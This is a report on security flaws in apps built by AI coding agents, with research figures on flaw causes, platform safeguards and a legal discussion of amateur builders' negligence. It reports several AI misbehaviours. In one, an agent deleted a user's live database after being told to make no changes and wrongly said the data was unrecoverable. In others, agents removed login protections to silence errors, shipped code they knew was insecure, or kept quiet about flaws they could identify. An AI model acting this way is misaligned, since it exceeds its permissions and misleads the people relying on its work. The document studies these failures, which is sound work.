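With Veracode's 45% error rate and only four such places, the chance of getting all four right is 0.55⁴, or about 9%, so about 91% of these apps would have a flaw. The exact match is a coincidence, and a real app has more than four places to go wrong. With twenty, an agent could get each one right about 89% of the time and about 91% of its apps would still have a flaw.

Real mistakes are not independent. Deng and colleagues found 5.9 flaws per app on average. If those flaws had been distributed at random, fewer than one app in 200 would have had none, but 18 did. Some apps are much larger than others, and an agent that omits a check on one page may well omit it on the next. This clustering lowers the share of flawed apps for a given number of flaws, so the formula describes the relationship only roughly and shouldn't be used to predict one figure from the other.

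The rate falls from 91% to 10% because Palmer's script looked for only one flaw, from outside, on one page. It falls again, to 1.3% or less, because the last figure adds a condition about content.

Taken together, the figures suggest that of 1,000 live AI-built apps, around 910 would have some vulnerability and 640 would have broken access control. Between 100 and 155 would have a database that any stranger could open, and perhaps 25 would be leaking private data at that moment. These are rough estimates, and any of them could be well off, because the figures come from different collections of apps.

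An insurer deciding whether to cover a builder would start with the 910, because an attacker may find any of those flaws later, while someone estimating how many people have a claim today would start with the 25. If 1% of Lovable's projects are live, which is a cautious assumption, and the same share of those (2.5%) are leaking, that would be more than 12,000 apps.

### Would a person have done better?

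These rates would be weaker evidence against AI if beginners or the cheapest freelancers built equally insecure apps. None of the studies described here ran a fair comparison, which would give the same description to an agent, novice programmers and low-cost contractors, and have auditors examine the results without knowing who made each one.

OWASP, the organisation behind the standard list of web-app risks, reports broken access control in 3.74% of the apps in its data. The figure for vibe-coded apps is 64%, about seventeen times higher. Deng and colleagues print both figures but warn readers not to compare them, because the apps and the detection methods differ so much. Method alone could account for a factor of that size, as the gap between their own audit and Escape's scan shows.

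SusVibes is misleading in the opposite direction, because it includes only tasks that programmers got wrong the first time. On first attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 37% and people would score zero, but this would not show that the agent is the safer programmer.

Two comparisons with purely human work offer weak evidence that AI-assisted work is less secure. According to IBM, one study of open-source projects found 2.74 times as many security issues in changes made with AI as in changes made by people alone. The security company GitGuardian reported that changes made with Claude Code exposed passwords and keys more than twice as often as human-only changes. However, IBM also attributes to the first study a 45% failure rate that looks like Veracode's, so it may have mixed up two sources. Both comparisons involve contributors to shared code, many of them presumably experienced, so they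 don't show how an agent compares with a novice.

A novice programmer may be the wrong comparison for the physiotherapist, because she would not have spent a year learning to program. Without the agent, she would have paid for a commercial booking service, hired someone, or kept using a paper diary, which can't leak online. Even if agents wrote code as secure as a cheap contractor's, they would increase the number of insecure apps, because some of the apps they build would not otherwise exist.

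When the security company Invicti examined generated web apps, it kept finding the same secrets and common login details written into the code. Careless freelancers would mostly choose different bad passwords, but if one model puts the same password into many apps, an attacker who discovers it in one can try it on all the others.

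## Which flaws come from the tool and which from the person using it?

When a model repeats the same password across apps, the flaw clearly comes from the model. But a builder may also have asked for something unsafe or skipped a step only they could take. To divide responsibility, a court would want to know who caused a flaw and who could reasonably have avoided it, and these may be different parties.

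The best evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who traced the origin of every flaw in their 200 apps. Two of the researchers separately read the faulty code, the saved changes that produced it and any surrounding comments, and labelled how each flaw arose. They merged their labels into eight "failure modes". The process took judgement, but the two had largely agreed before they compared notes.

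### Eight ways an app becomes insecure

In the largest group, 55.5% of the flaws, the agent broke a security rule that the app needed but nobody had stated. One app took text from an outside service and put it straight into a web page. In simplified code:

```
page.write(outsideText)
```

The safe version has one more step:

```
page.write(showAsPlainText(outsideText))
```

Without that step, an attacker who gets a script into the text can run it in a visitor's browser. Ordinary text produces the same page with or without it, so a builder who tries out the app sees no difference. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in prototypes the research team built. The models worked from the requirements they were given and ignored missing or vague ones until the team spelled them out.

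Forgotten tasks are a much smaller group, at 4.2%, but the researchers rated 90% of them critical or high in severity. One app had a sign-in page that worked roughly like this:

```
signIn(email, password):
    user = findUser(email)
    // TODO: check the password once the database has a field for it
    // For now, just log them in
    logIn(user)
```

The lines that begin with slashes are notes, which the computer skips. Anyone who types a customer's email address can get into that customer's account with any password. The builder types her own password, gets in, and concludes that the login works.

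The table lists all eight modes. Its last column is an inference from the researchers' descriptions, not one of their findings, and assumes that the builder cannot read code. "Tool" covers both the agent and the platform that runs it.

| What went wrong | Share of flaws | Example | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent missed an unstated security rule | 55.5% | Outside text went into a page unprotected | Tool |
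| The design was fit only for a demo | 14.7% | The app stored login tokens in an encoding that anyone can reverse | Tool and builder |
| A new protection did not cover older code | 9.3% | A new key check left 11 older entry points open | Tool |
| A fix for a visible error weakened security | 8.4% | The agent got around a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password | Tool |
| The agent left a step to the user | 6.1% | The user put a database backup on a public code site | Tool and builder |
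| The agent forgot a task | 4.2% | The sign-in page never checked passwords | Tool |
| The agent called a function that does not exist | 1.1% | The app kept running without working encryption | Tool |
| The instructions were insecure | 0.8% | A project guide told the agent to hide a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher | Builder first, then tool |

Under this classification, the tool alone was in a position to prevent about 78% of the flaws, and the tool and builder together about 21%. For less than 1%, the builder was mainly the one in a position to prevent them.

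Some of these placements are debatable. Fixes that weakened security are under "tool" because a builder who pastes in an error message wants the error to stop and can't see that the agent removed a protection to do it. Demo designs are under both because the agent chose the unsafe shortcut, but the builder decided to give the demo to real users and may have asked for a demo in the first place. The backup is also a shared failure, since the agent could have automatically kept the file out of the public copy and the user could have asked what it contained before uploading it.

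The largest group affects the totals most, and part of it may also belong under both tool and person. The physiotherapist knows things about her practice that the agent can't infer from a request for "a diary page", such as whether her receptionist may read the pain diaries. The agent could ask about these, but it can infer without asking that strangers shouldn't read the diaries.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents are worst at rules that depend on how people will use the app. The researchers gave six agents 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. The agents produced working, secure code in 34% of the tasks about memory safety, where the protection is usually a check beside the code in question. They did so in 18% of the tasks about access control and below 1% of those about which data to withhold.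 The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the ranking of the categories is more informative than the percentages.

The builder's share is probably too low, because the researchers could identify an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments, where people rarely save their prompts. The missing prompts could also hide the tool's mistakes, because some users may have asked for a protection that the agent then left out. The evidence might be better in a lawsuit, since Lovable, at least, stores its customers' conversations with its AI, as its own leak showed, and a court could order it to produce them.

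### Making the same request again

A flaw's history shows how it arose, but not whether a different tool or request would have prevented it. To test that, Deng and colleagues selected 70 of the flaws, covering every mode except invented functions. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back.

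For the baseline, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing about the baseline. The researchers ran every set-up three times on every flaw, for 210 runs per set-up and 1,680 in all.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
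| Harness with added security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request that the agent review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |
| Weakest model (Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Strongest model (Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code requires no technical knowledge, yet it cut the number of returning flaws by more than half. For unstated security rules, the number fell from 16 of 66 runs to 4. This is the most awkward result for builders, because one who never asked could be accused of skipping an easy precaution. But the platform could add the same words to every request automatically, and is far more likely to know that they help. The hardened harness, which the platform controls entirely, did about as well.

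The detailed technical request nearly doubled the rate. The researchers concluded from the agent's logs that it followed the technical instructions more literally and used less of its own security judgement. A conscientious builder could easily cause the same problem, for instance by asking a second chatbot to turn her one-paragraph description into a professional specification.

Detail about security seems to have the opposite effect. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two agents build 100 apps each, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without, for a total of 400. The paragraph cut the number of problems that scanners reported per app by about a third. It also roughly doubled the number of ready-made software packages the apps relied on, which brought in more packages with known serious flaws. The physiotherapist could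 copy this paragraph but probably couldn't have written it, because it names specific techniques for storing passwords and handling database commands.

In the tests by Wu and colleagues, adding one sentence that asked for secure code also raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure, from about 25% to 46%. The same sentence raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share by only one percentage point, and no model improved much at withholding data. How much asking helps therefore depends on which model the platform has chosen, and the builder may not know that.

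Chance also plays a part. Deng and colleagues compared three identical runs for each of 560 combinations of a flaw and a set-up, and in 123 of them the results differed. Two builders could make the same request of the same tool and only one of them end up with the flaw, so it would be hard to say that builder had been less careful.

The replay shows that changing either the tool or the request can prevent flaws, but not how often a new app will be insecure. It covered only 70 flaws that an agent had already produced once and that the researchers could reconstruct. A run counted as safe if the original flaw did not recur, even if the agent introduced another. Small differences in the table mean little. Sol, the strongest model, did worse than Terra by a single run, so it brought no visible benefit, but one run is too small a difference to show that it was worse. Rare modes were overrepresented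 in the selection compared with the 200 apps, but correcting for this leaves the baseline at about 25%.

### Newer models

The replay used only GPT-5.6 models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. Models are generally getting safer. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared successive models from several developers and found that in every family, the newest model produced code that was both functional and secure more often than the first did. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, was not asked to write secure code but did so in 87% of its attempts at 48 tasks. For six of the tasks, however, its code was insecure in all five attempts.

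That is far above Claude Fable 5.1's 37% on Endor Labs' version of SusVibes, probably in large part because those tasks are harder. Neither figure shows which of the eight modes the newer models have overcome.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on something close to one of the modes. The researchers removed a piece of code at each of 20 places in real projects and had agents write it again. Each agent did this in two versions of the project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was safe. When the similar code was unsafe, the share of secure results fell by 25 to 49 percentage points across the five models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

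This matters for a builder who keeps adding features, because if the first page of her app lacks a check, the agent may model the next page on it. However, the projects in this test were written in C and C++, which builders' web apps seldom use. In a separate test on web software, the average gap between safe and unsafe surrounding code was about 8 points, though that test did not include the two newest models.

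### Risks the agent identified but did not fix

In the replay, the flaw returned in 434 runs. In 90 of them, or 20.7%, the agent acknowledged the risk in its log but delivered the insecure code anyway. Deng and colleagues found that the agent often wrote a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a secure solution. A programmer might act on a comment in the code, but a builder who never opens the code will not see it.

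The newer models can also often identify flaws in their code that they didn't mention when they delivered it. Sun and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra whether flawed code they had written contained any bugs. Opus 5.5 named the specific flaw in 64% of cases and Astra in 76%. When delivering the code, Opus 5.5 had mentioned the flaw in only 12% of cases and Astra in none.

These results weaken any platform's claim that it could not have foreseen such flaws, since asking its own agent one more question would often have revealed them. The builder could have asked that question too. But all the code in this part of the study was flawed, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms, and a builder who receives a list of ten supposed bugs cannot tell which are real. Telling the agent in advance to review its changes had little effect in the replay. A separate check after the work is finished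 may do better, but none of these studies compared the two on the same tasks.

### What a non-programmer can be expected to notice

Deng and colleagues describe a mismatch between what users are responsible for and what they are able to do. The agent does most of the design and coding, but many agents leave security review, deployment and maintenance to the user, who may not know how to do them. How serious this is depends on what untrained people notice and understand, and there is little evidence on that.

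Builders seem to know that AI-written code can be faulty. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups gave similar answers about how often the code is fragile or hides deeper problems. But non-developers were the most likely to give up on an error because they couldn't understand the code. The only respondents who reported never checking code before using it were also non-developers, while about 45% of professionals said they always check.

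A builder would therefore struggle to argue that she had no reason to doubt the code. But general doubt would not help her find a missing database rule. The survey also covered general code quality, not security specifically, and relied on self-reported habits.

A working app may even reduce her doubt. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites older studies in which people who built spreadsheets without training accepted wrong results as correct far more often than they rejected correct ones. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce numbers made them more confident in it. Fawzy and colleagues cite research in which untrained users often failed to find errors in AI-written code even when explicitly warned to look for them.

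Guidance may help. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), ten people without technical training used a guided tool to find and fix security problems in an AI assistant. Afterwards, they said they had overestimated how well they understood the risks. The sample is very small, and securing one's own assistant is different from securing an app that holds other people's records.

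Professional developers often overlook security too. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers security-related programming tasks and told them that security would count. Only two mentioned security in their requests to the AI, an older version of GitHub Copilot, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied 15 professionals, most of whom did not address security in a coding task even though an interview beforehand might have reminded them of it. If a court judged the physiotherapist by what professionals actually do, her failure to mention security would look fairly ordinary.

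Some evidence also suggests that security training makes little difference once an AI is helping. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found that among participants who used Google's Gemini, those without security experience scored no worse on security than those with it. But people without security experience may still know how to program, so this finding may not apply to non-programmers.

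Human involvement appears to make code more secure. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions with coding agents and ran a scanner on the resulting changes. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when a person and an agent shared the work and 0.12 when a person worked alone. Some of this difference may arise because people vibe code when security matters less to them. A person who shares the coding can also presumably code, so a non-programmer probably could not achieve the lower rate just by paying more attention.

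None of these studies examines whether non-programmers understand a security warning shown when they are about to publish an app, or what they do next. An experiment testing this would help assess cases like the exam app, where Lovable said it was up to the developer to act on its scan results. Lovable's position would be reasonable if most people understood the warning and published anyway, but the warning would be weak grounds for shifting responsibility to them if they could not tell a serious warning from a trivial one, or if they asked the agent to deal with it and believed the reply.

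## What can the platforms prevent, and what do they do?

A warning works only if the builder understands it, but a platform can prevent many flaws without involving the builder. The platform writes the agent's standing instructions, and in the replay by Deng and colleagues, adding security rules to these instructions more than halved the number of flaws that recurred. The platform also decides which database the agent can reach, who can open a new app and what happens when the builder presses "publish".

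The table shows what three platforms offered in late 2026, according to Lovable's security guide, Replit's *Project Security Center*, Base44's *Running a security scan* and the companies' related help pages. "Automatic" means the builder does not have to do anything.

| Control | Lovable | Replit | Base44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting who can open the app | Optional; public by default | Public by default in personal accounts, private in organisations' accounts | Private apps need a paid plan; the starting setting depends on the app |
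| Sign-in supplied by the platform | Included | Included | Included |
| Spotting exposed keys | Automatic when the builder pastes a key into the chat | Automatic in files the agent changes | Part of a scan the builder starts |
| Quick scan before publishing | Automatic, free | Automatic | Builder starts it; free |
| Scan of the app's whole code | Builder starts it; free | Builder starts it; paid | Builder starts it; paid |
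| Refusing to publish an app with critical flaws | Optional; off by default, except in new Enterprise accounts | Optional switch | Warning only |
| Separate test and live data | Withdrawn in October 2026 | Automatic | Optional, paid; off by default |
| Checks after launch | Scheduled scans on the Enterprise plan only | Automatic and free for known flaws in packages | Builder starts them |

### Who can open the app

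When a platform keeps an app private, it requires visitors to sign in before it sends them any page. The platform handles the sign-in itself, so the agent doesn't have to write login code, where it could make mistakes. This protection would have stopped leaks like those from the Grok-built apps, which anyone with the address could open.

The physiotherapist could use such a setting by inviting each patient by email. Lovable now lets builders on its free plan do this. As recently as March 2026, Lovable's *Can I restrict who can access my published app?* said that restricted publishing was available only on business plans and told builders on the free plan to add their own login page. Base44 still charges for private apps. Its *Managing access* says that the platform automatically lets visitors use apps that resemble public websites, such as portfolios, without a login. If a data table in such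 an app has no permission rules, it is also open to anyone on the internet.

According to Replit's *Private deployments*, the default is private for organisations and public for individuals. A public default suits a portfolio, but it also applies when a sole practitioner publishes a pain diary from a personal account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios in May that customers could change privacy settings "at any time with a single click", but Replit's current instructions require the owner to take the app offline, choose a new setting and publish again.

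Lovable responded differently to its own leak, by removing a choice that its customers had misunderstood. Since 22 April 2026, according to Lovable's *Project visibility*, nobody can make a project's source code and chats public. The company kept finished apps public by default.

A private setting only keeps out people without an invitation. Anna has one, and once she is in, her browser may receive the database's public key. If the diary table has no row rules, she can read Ben's notes. A ready-made sign-in can confirm that a visitor is Anna, which prevents mistakes like the sign-in page that never checked passwords, but the agent still has to write the rules about what she may see.

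Base44's scan looks for one flaw in those rules, a profile field that a patient can edit to gain the therapist's access. It lists each such field and the tables whose rules depend on it. The repair locks the field so that only the app's editors can change it.

### Databases that start closed

Supabase's controls work in the database itself, so they can protect apps from any platform that uses it.

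| Supabase control | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Row-level security on new tables | On by default for tables made in the dashboard; optional for tables made any other way |
| Blocking outside requests to new tables | Default for new projects, phased in from 30 May 2026; scheduled for existing projects on 30 October |
| Cancelling secret keys found in public code on GitHub | Automatic, for the newer type of key |
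| Emails about tables without row rules | Automatic |

The project's owner can install a trigger that turns on row-level security for every new table, including those that agents create by command. Supabase has reduced the set-up to one click. A builder won't know she needs the trigger, but a platform could install it in every project it creates.

It is unclear how far the October change has progressed. In November, Supabase's guide to row-level security still described new tables in existing projects as open by default.

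The emails arrive after the mistake, and the recipient may never have heard of row-level security. Supabase also sends a weekly summary of other weaknesses, and its dashboard includes an AI assistant that can write the missing rules. But Supabase considers customers responsible for the security of their apps.

Unlike the public key in the browser code, some keys have to stay secret. If the diary app texts reminders to patients, it needs a key to a texting service account, and a thief who finds that key can run up the bill. When a builder pastes a key into Lovable's chat, Lovable detects it and helps her store it where only code on a server can reach it. Supabase's cancellation of leaked keys is a further safeguard, but it relies on GitHub's search of public code, which would not find a key in the code of a live page.

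### Keeping the agent away from live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent told him the data could not be recovered, but he restored it from an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test data from live data.

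*Is Replit Safe in 2026?*, a page by Superblocks, which sells its own app builder, presents the ability to restore earlier versions as Replit's response to the deletion. Separation protects more, because a builder can restore data only after noticing that it is gone.

According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent experiments on a test database while the physiotherapist is building. Her patients' entries go into a separate live database, which the agent can read through a copy but cannot change. When she publishes a new version, Replit applies any changes in the test database's structure, such as a new column, to the live one. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets her try the app on a copy and waits for her approval.

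Data can still be deleted in one way, when the agent renames a column. If it renames "pain" to "pain_score", Replit asks the builder to confirm that this is a rename. If she doesn't, Replit drops the old column and every pain score in it, so she has to understand the question to answer it safely.

The separation also took time to reach everyone. Under Replit's older system, a copied app still used the original app's database, and Replit did not shut down the last of these shared databases until June 2026.

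Lovable, by contrast, tried separate test and live databases but ended the experiment on 23 October 2026, so a builder now works on the same data her published app uses. Drafts let her preview changes to the app, but Lovable notes that they don't provide a second database.

Its instructions for the switch suggest that two databases might not suit beginners because they can be confusing. The instructions cover builders whose real data had ended up in the test database while the live one was empty, and published apps that were reading from the test database. But Replit's approach shows that a platform can manage the split for beginners, and a single database leaves Lovable's customers more dependent on backups if an agent makes the kind of mistake Lemkin's agent made.

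Base44's separate test database is a paid option that is off by default. Base44's *Testing your data* advises builders to specify which database they mean when they ask the AI to add, edit or delete records, and to check afterwards that the change was made in the right one.

### What a scan can and cannot see

Suppose the agent has written this rule for the diary table:

```
create policy "Read diary" on diary
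for select to anon, authenticated
using ( true );
```

Here "select" means reading, "anon" means visitors who have not signed in, and the last line is the condition that a row must meet. Every row meets the condition "true", so any visitor can read the whole diary. A scan that checks only whether row-level security is on and the table has a rule will pass this table. Palmer objected to Lovable's first scan for this reason, but the current automatic scan flags rules that let everyone in.

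But the same rule would be correct for the clinic's price list, and Supabase's own instructions use it for a table of public announcements. A scanner therefore has to determine what a table is for before it can identify a leak. A rule that admits anyone who has signed in is harder to judge. It would suit a noticeboard for patients, but on the diary table it would let Ben read Anna's entries.

An agent can also bypass a correct rule by accident. It might create a view, a saved query that the app can read like a table, to list each patient's worst days for the physiotherapist. Supabase warns that views ignore row-level security by default, so the view could expose those diary entries to anyone who queries it, even if the diary's own rules are correct.

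A more reliable check is to try the app as different people. Supabase's example test for a single table makes 14 attempts, as a signed-out visitor, as the owner of a record and as another user, and checks that each succeeds or fails as it should. The physiotherapist could not write this test herself, but a platform's agent could write it if it first asked her in plain words who should be able to see what.

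Quick scans check much less than this. Lovable (2026) introduced an automatic scan in June that takes 10 to 15 seconds. It covers database settings and known flaws in packages but does not look for mistakes in the app's own logic, so it would probably miss one like the exam app's backwards login check. A deep scan does look for such mistakes, but it usually takes 3 to 13 minutes, according to Lovable's *Security view*, and does not run automatically before publication. If the quick scan finds nothing and no earlier findings are open, Lovable's publishing window still reports that there are no security issues, according to Lovable's publishing guide.

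Base44 scans an app's code for missing access checks only on paid plans, but its free scan tests whether a stranger could run the app's backend code.

### How often scans are wrong

There is little public evidence on how many flaws these scans miss or how many false alarms they raise. Lovable reported that builders ignored about 20% fewer findings once its scanner could remember their earlier decisions. But builders ignore real flaws as well as false alarms, so this figure is not an error rate.

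Xie (2026) tested VibeGuard, a tool that inspects a project just before publication and blocks it if it breaks a set of rules. Xie built eight small projects, planted flaws in seven and left one clean. The tool detected all 17 planted flaws and raised two false alarms, so about 89% of its detections were right. It blocked the seven flawed projects and passed the clean one.

Xie treats the perfect detection rate as an upper limit, because real projects contain subtler flaws than planted ones. The test included only one clean project, which is too few to estimate how often VibeGuard would block a safe app. VibeGuard looks for exposed keys, private files and risky packages, so its results don't apply to broken access control.

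The harm from false alarms also depends on what a platform is trying to block. Suppose a scan catches 90% of the apps that have a problem and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. These invented rates can be applied to the earlier rough estimates for 1,000 live AI-built apps.

| Problem the scan looks for | Apps that have it | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
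| Broken access control | 640 | 576 | 36 | 94% |
| Database open to any stranger | 155 | 140 | 85 | 62% |
| Private data leaking now | 25 | 23 | 98 | 19% |

Broken access control is so common that even a platform with a mediocre scanner would be justified in most of its blocks. A platform that wanted to block only apps that leak private data would need a far more accurate scanner, or most of the apps it blocked would not be leaking any.

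### After launch

A safe app can become unsafe without anyone changing it, because researchers keep finding flaws in the packages it uses. Replit checks its customers' packages against each newly announced flaw for free. Its agent can also prepare a fix, but this option is off by default and costs money, and the owner still has to approve the fix and republish the app.

Lovable reserves scheduled scans for its Enterprise plan. Administrators on its business plans can search for published apps that have no owner or no recent activity. Lovable may take abandoned apps on the free plan offline and pause their databases, but only after a year with no visits, no edits and no login by the account's owner, so one visit a year could keep a forgotten patient diary online.

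App stores can refuse an app before anyone installs it. The Next Web reported that vibe-coding tools drove an 84% increase in submissions to Apple's App Store, so reviewers have more to check. But the physiotherapist publishes her diary at a web address without submitting it to a store. Even with a phone app, a reviewer who only taps through the screens would overlook a missing database rule, as she would.

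### Whether platforms should refuse to publish

Lovable can block the publishing of apps with critical flaws. It recommends that every customer turn this block on, but Lovable's *Privacy and security settings* lists it as off by default for almost everyone. If the block is off, a builder who uses Lovable's built-in database sees up to three critical findings and a "Publish anyway" button. Even when it is on, she can bypass it by marking a finding as ignored and choosing a reason such as "I accept this risk". In the diary app, Anna and Ben bear most of that risk without having agreed to it.

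The platforms' first objection to compulsory blocking is that it slows builders down. Lovable presented its faster scan as a way to spare them a wait of minutes, and promised that deep scans would never block publication. But a 15-second scan would barely delay builders, and even a 15-minute deep scan would be a short wait before an app first collects health records.

Repairs are a bigger obstacle than scans. Base44 warns that fixing permissions can break a page where visitors look up a booking without logging in. A programmer could fix the page, but a builder might be left with an app she can't publish or repair. She might also have to pay, because Lovable gives each account ten free fixes, each of which becomes available again after 24 hours, and charges for any beyond that. If a platform made blocking compulsory on these terms, it could end up charging customers to correct its own agent's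 mistakes. It could avoid this by covering the cost of repairing flaws that the agent introduced.

A platform could let anyone publish a prototype to invited testers and require a clean scan only when the app opens to the public or starts collecting personal details. Many projects are prototypes that hold no real data, and blocking them all until they pass a scan would delay their makers needlessly. Lovable already has most of the features this would require. Its deep scan lowers the severity of some findings when only a company's own staff can open the app. On the Enterprise plan, it also checks published apps for personal data and lets companies block publication until someone has dealt with what it finds.

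Blocking could also give a false sense of safety, because a builder whose app passes may conclude that it is secure. Lovable warns that passing does not prove this. The risk is a good reason to word the result carefully, but it is just as great when a scan that blocks nothing reports no security issues.

Finally, the platforms argue that publishing is the customer's decision. When Red Access reported thousands of exposed apps, Base44's spokesperson, Blake Brodie, told Axios that a publicly accessible app is no more evidence of a security flaw than a public web page. But some owners never understood the publishing setting, and Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, doubted that anyone could "educate the whole world around security".

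Koul and colleagues favour fixed checks that stop unsafe code whatever the agent or the user decides, along with templates that are private by default. They write for companies with engineers who can maintain such checks. Xie argues more generally that security can't depend on human review when the point of vibe coding is to skip it.

Lovable and Replit set stricter defaults for their larger customers. Lovable turns blocking on in new Enterprise accounts, and Replit makes organisations' apps private by default. Individuals start with weaker settings, even though they usually have nobody to catch a mistake and larger customers are the most likely to employ someone who would. One reason may be that a company has an administrator who can deal with a wrongly blocked app. An individual would need help from the platform's staff, so compulsory blocking would also require responsive support.

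## What does the person who published the app owe to the people it harms?

If a lone builder publishes an unsafe app, the people it harms will usually turn to her first. Existing law does much to establish whether she is responsible. A defendant can be negligent without having read the code, and European data protection law places its main duties on whoever decided to collect the data. Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) nevertheless warns that when a court asks who is responsible for harm done by vibe-coded software, "the answer is silence". *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) also finds it unclear who answers for flaws that no person has examined. For the person who published the app, the harder questions are how much skill a court will expect of her and which kinds of harm she must pay for.

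### How courts judge an amateur

In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), an English householder, Mr Cooper, had fitted a new handle to his back door. When Mr Wells, a tradesman who had called at the house, pulled the door hard to shut it, the handle came off and he fell. The Court of Appeal held Cooper to the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter doing that job, whatever his own ability, but not to the quality that a professional promises a paying customer. An expert thought Cooper should have used longer screws, but the court found that he had met the standard, so Wells lost.

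Later courts and commentators have read *Wells* differently. In Ireland, a farmer named Cogan replaced a broken door panel with ordinary window glass. Years later his son tripped and fell through it, and a guest, Elaine Newman, lost an eye to a shard. The trial judge dismissed her claim because a householder could not be expected to know the building regulations, according to Irish Legal News' *Court of Appeal*. The appeal judges reversed that decision in 2017, and Newman received €200,000. They took *Wells* to require the skill of a reasonably competent tradesman, who would have used safety glass. The Advertiser's *D.I.Y Enthusiasts –Beware!* explains that such a tradesman must be able to do the job safely but need not know the latest regulations, as a professional would.

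In *James v Butler*, an English case from 2005, the defendant lost even under a standard that sounds more lenient. A neighbour had paid Butler, a labourer, to help put up a conservatory. Butler tightened a screw with his fingers and went to fetch a screwdriver, and a strut fell and injured the neighbour's eye. The trade magazine Building reported that the standard depends on the type of activity, not the type of person doing it, but described that standard as the skill of a reasonably good DIY enthusiast. Butler was liable because almost any handyman could have secured the screw.

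The difference matters to a builder because a competent web developer would turn on row-level security for a table of health notes, while a reasonably skilled amateur who works only through an AI agent may never have heard of it.

American courts often follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law written by judges, lawyers and scholars at the American Law Institute. Section 283 of its second edition requires every adult to act as "a reasonable man under like circumstances" would. Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* prints it beside an older case in which the court refused to base the standard on each person's own judgement, because that would vary like "the length of the foot of each individual". Under Section 299, an act may be negligent if a reasonable person in the actor's position would have recognised that doing it safely took more competence than the actor had.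 The builder may therefore be negligent for publishing the app without help, even if she could never have found the flaw.

### Competent developer, or someone who knows when to get help?

One argument for holding the physiotherapist to a developer's standard is that a missing database rule exposes patients equally, whoever left it out. Patients such as Anna also can't tell from the diary page who or what wrote it. If the standard were lower for less skilled builders, Anna would bear more of the loss the less her physiotherapist knew about software. English judges used similar reasoning in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), when they held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one.

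But English law does not always demand the skill of the best-qualified person who might have done a job. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a customer developed an infection after a jeweller pierced her ears, and the judge held that the jeweller had to take the care expected of a jeweller, not a surgeon. Anna likewise knows that she is dealing with a physiotherapist, not a software company. A householder can also test a new door handle by pulling it, but someone trying out the app would not see most of the flaws that Deng and colleagues traced. A standard that a builder could not meet with any amount of effort would in effect forbid her to publish.

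That may be the right result for some apps. The judges in *Wells* added that some work takes such specialised skill, and is so dangerous when done badly, that a householder is careless to attempt it instead of hiring an expert. Building an app that stores health notes could be work of that kind. The physiotherapist would then lose under either standard, because a competent developer would have protected the table and a sensible amateur would have paid someone to check the app or not stored the notes.

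The two standards lead to different results when less is at stake. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average, a method that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Skipping the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is its cost, *P* the reduction in the chance of harm and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose a security check costs $1,500 and lowers the chance of a leak from 2.5% to 0.5%. If a leak would do $500 of harm to each of 300 patients, the check prevents 0.02 × $150,000, or $3,000, on average, so the physiotherapist should buy it. If the app holds only a choir's email addresses and a leak would do $10 of harm to each of 300 singers, the check prevents $60, and skipping it is reasonable. These numbers are invented, and courts seldom do the sum so exactly, but they do expect more care where more harm is likely.

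Easy precautions pass this test even for the choir. A builder can run the free scan, keep the app private and ask for production-ready code, a request that helped in the replay by Deng and colleagues. She could object that many professional developers also forget security, which would help her, but a common practice can itself be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case of 1932, judges found tugboats unfit for sea because they lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

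She could also argue that the platform was the expert she hired. English courts accept that someone who gives technical work such as lift maintenance to a competent contractor may have taken enough care. But unlike a contractor, a platform sells a tool rather than taking on the job, and it usually makes the customer responsible for checking the result. Her argument would be stronger if the platform had told her that it had found no security issues, because a person who can't read code has little else to rely on. Lovable's publishing window shows such a message after a clean quick scan.

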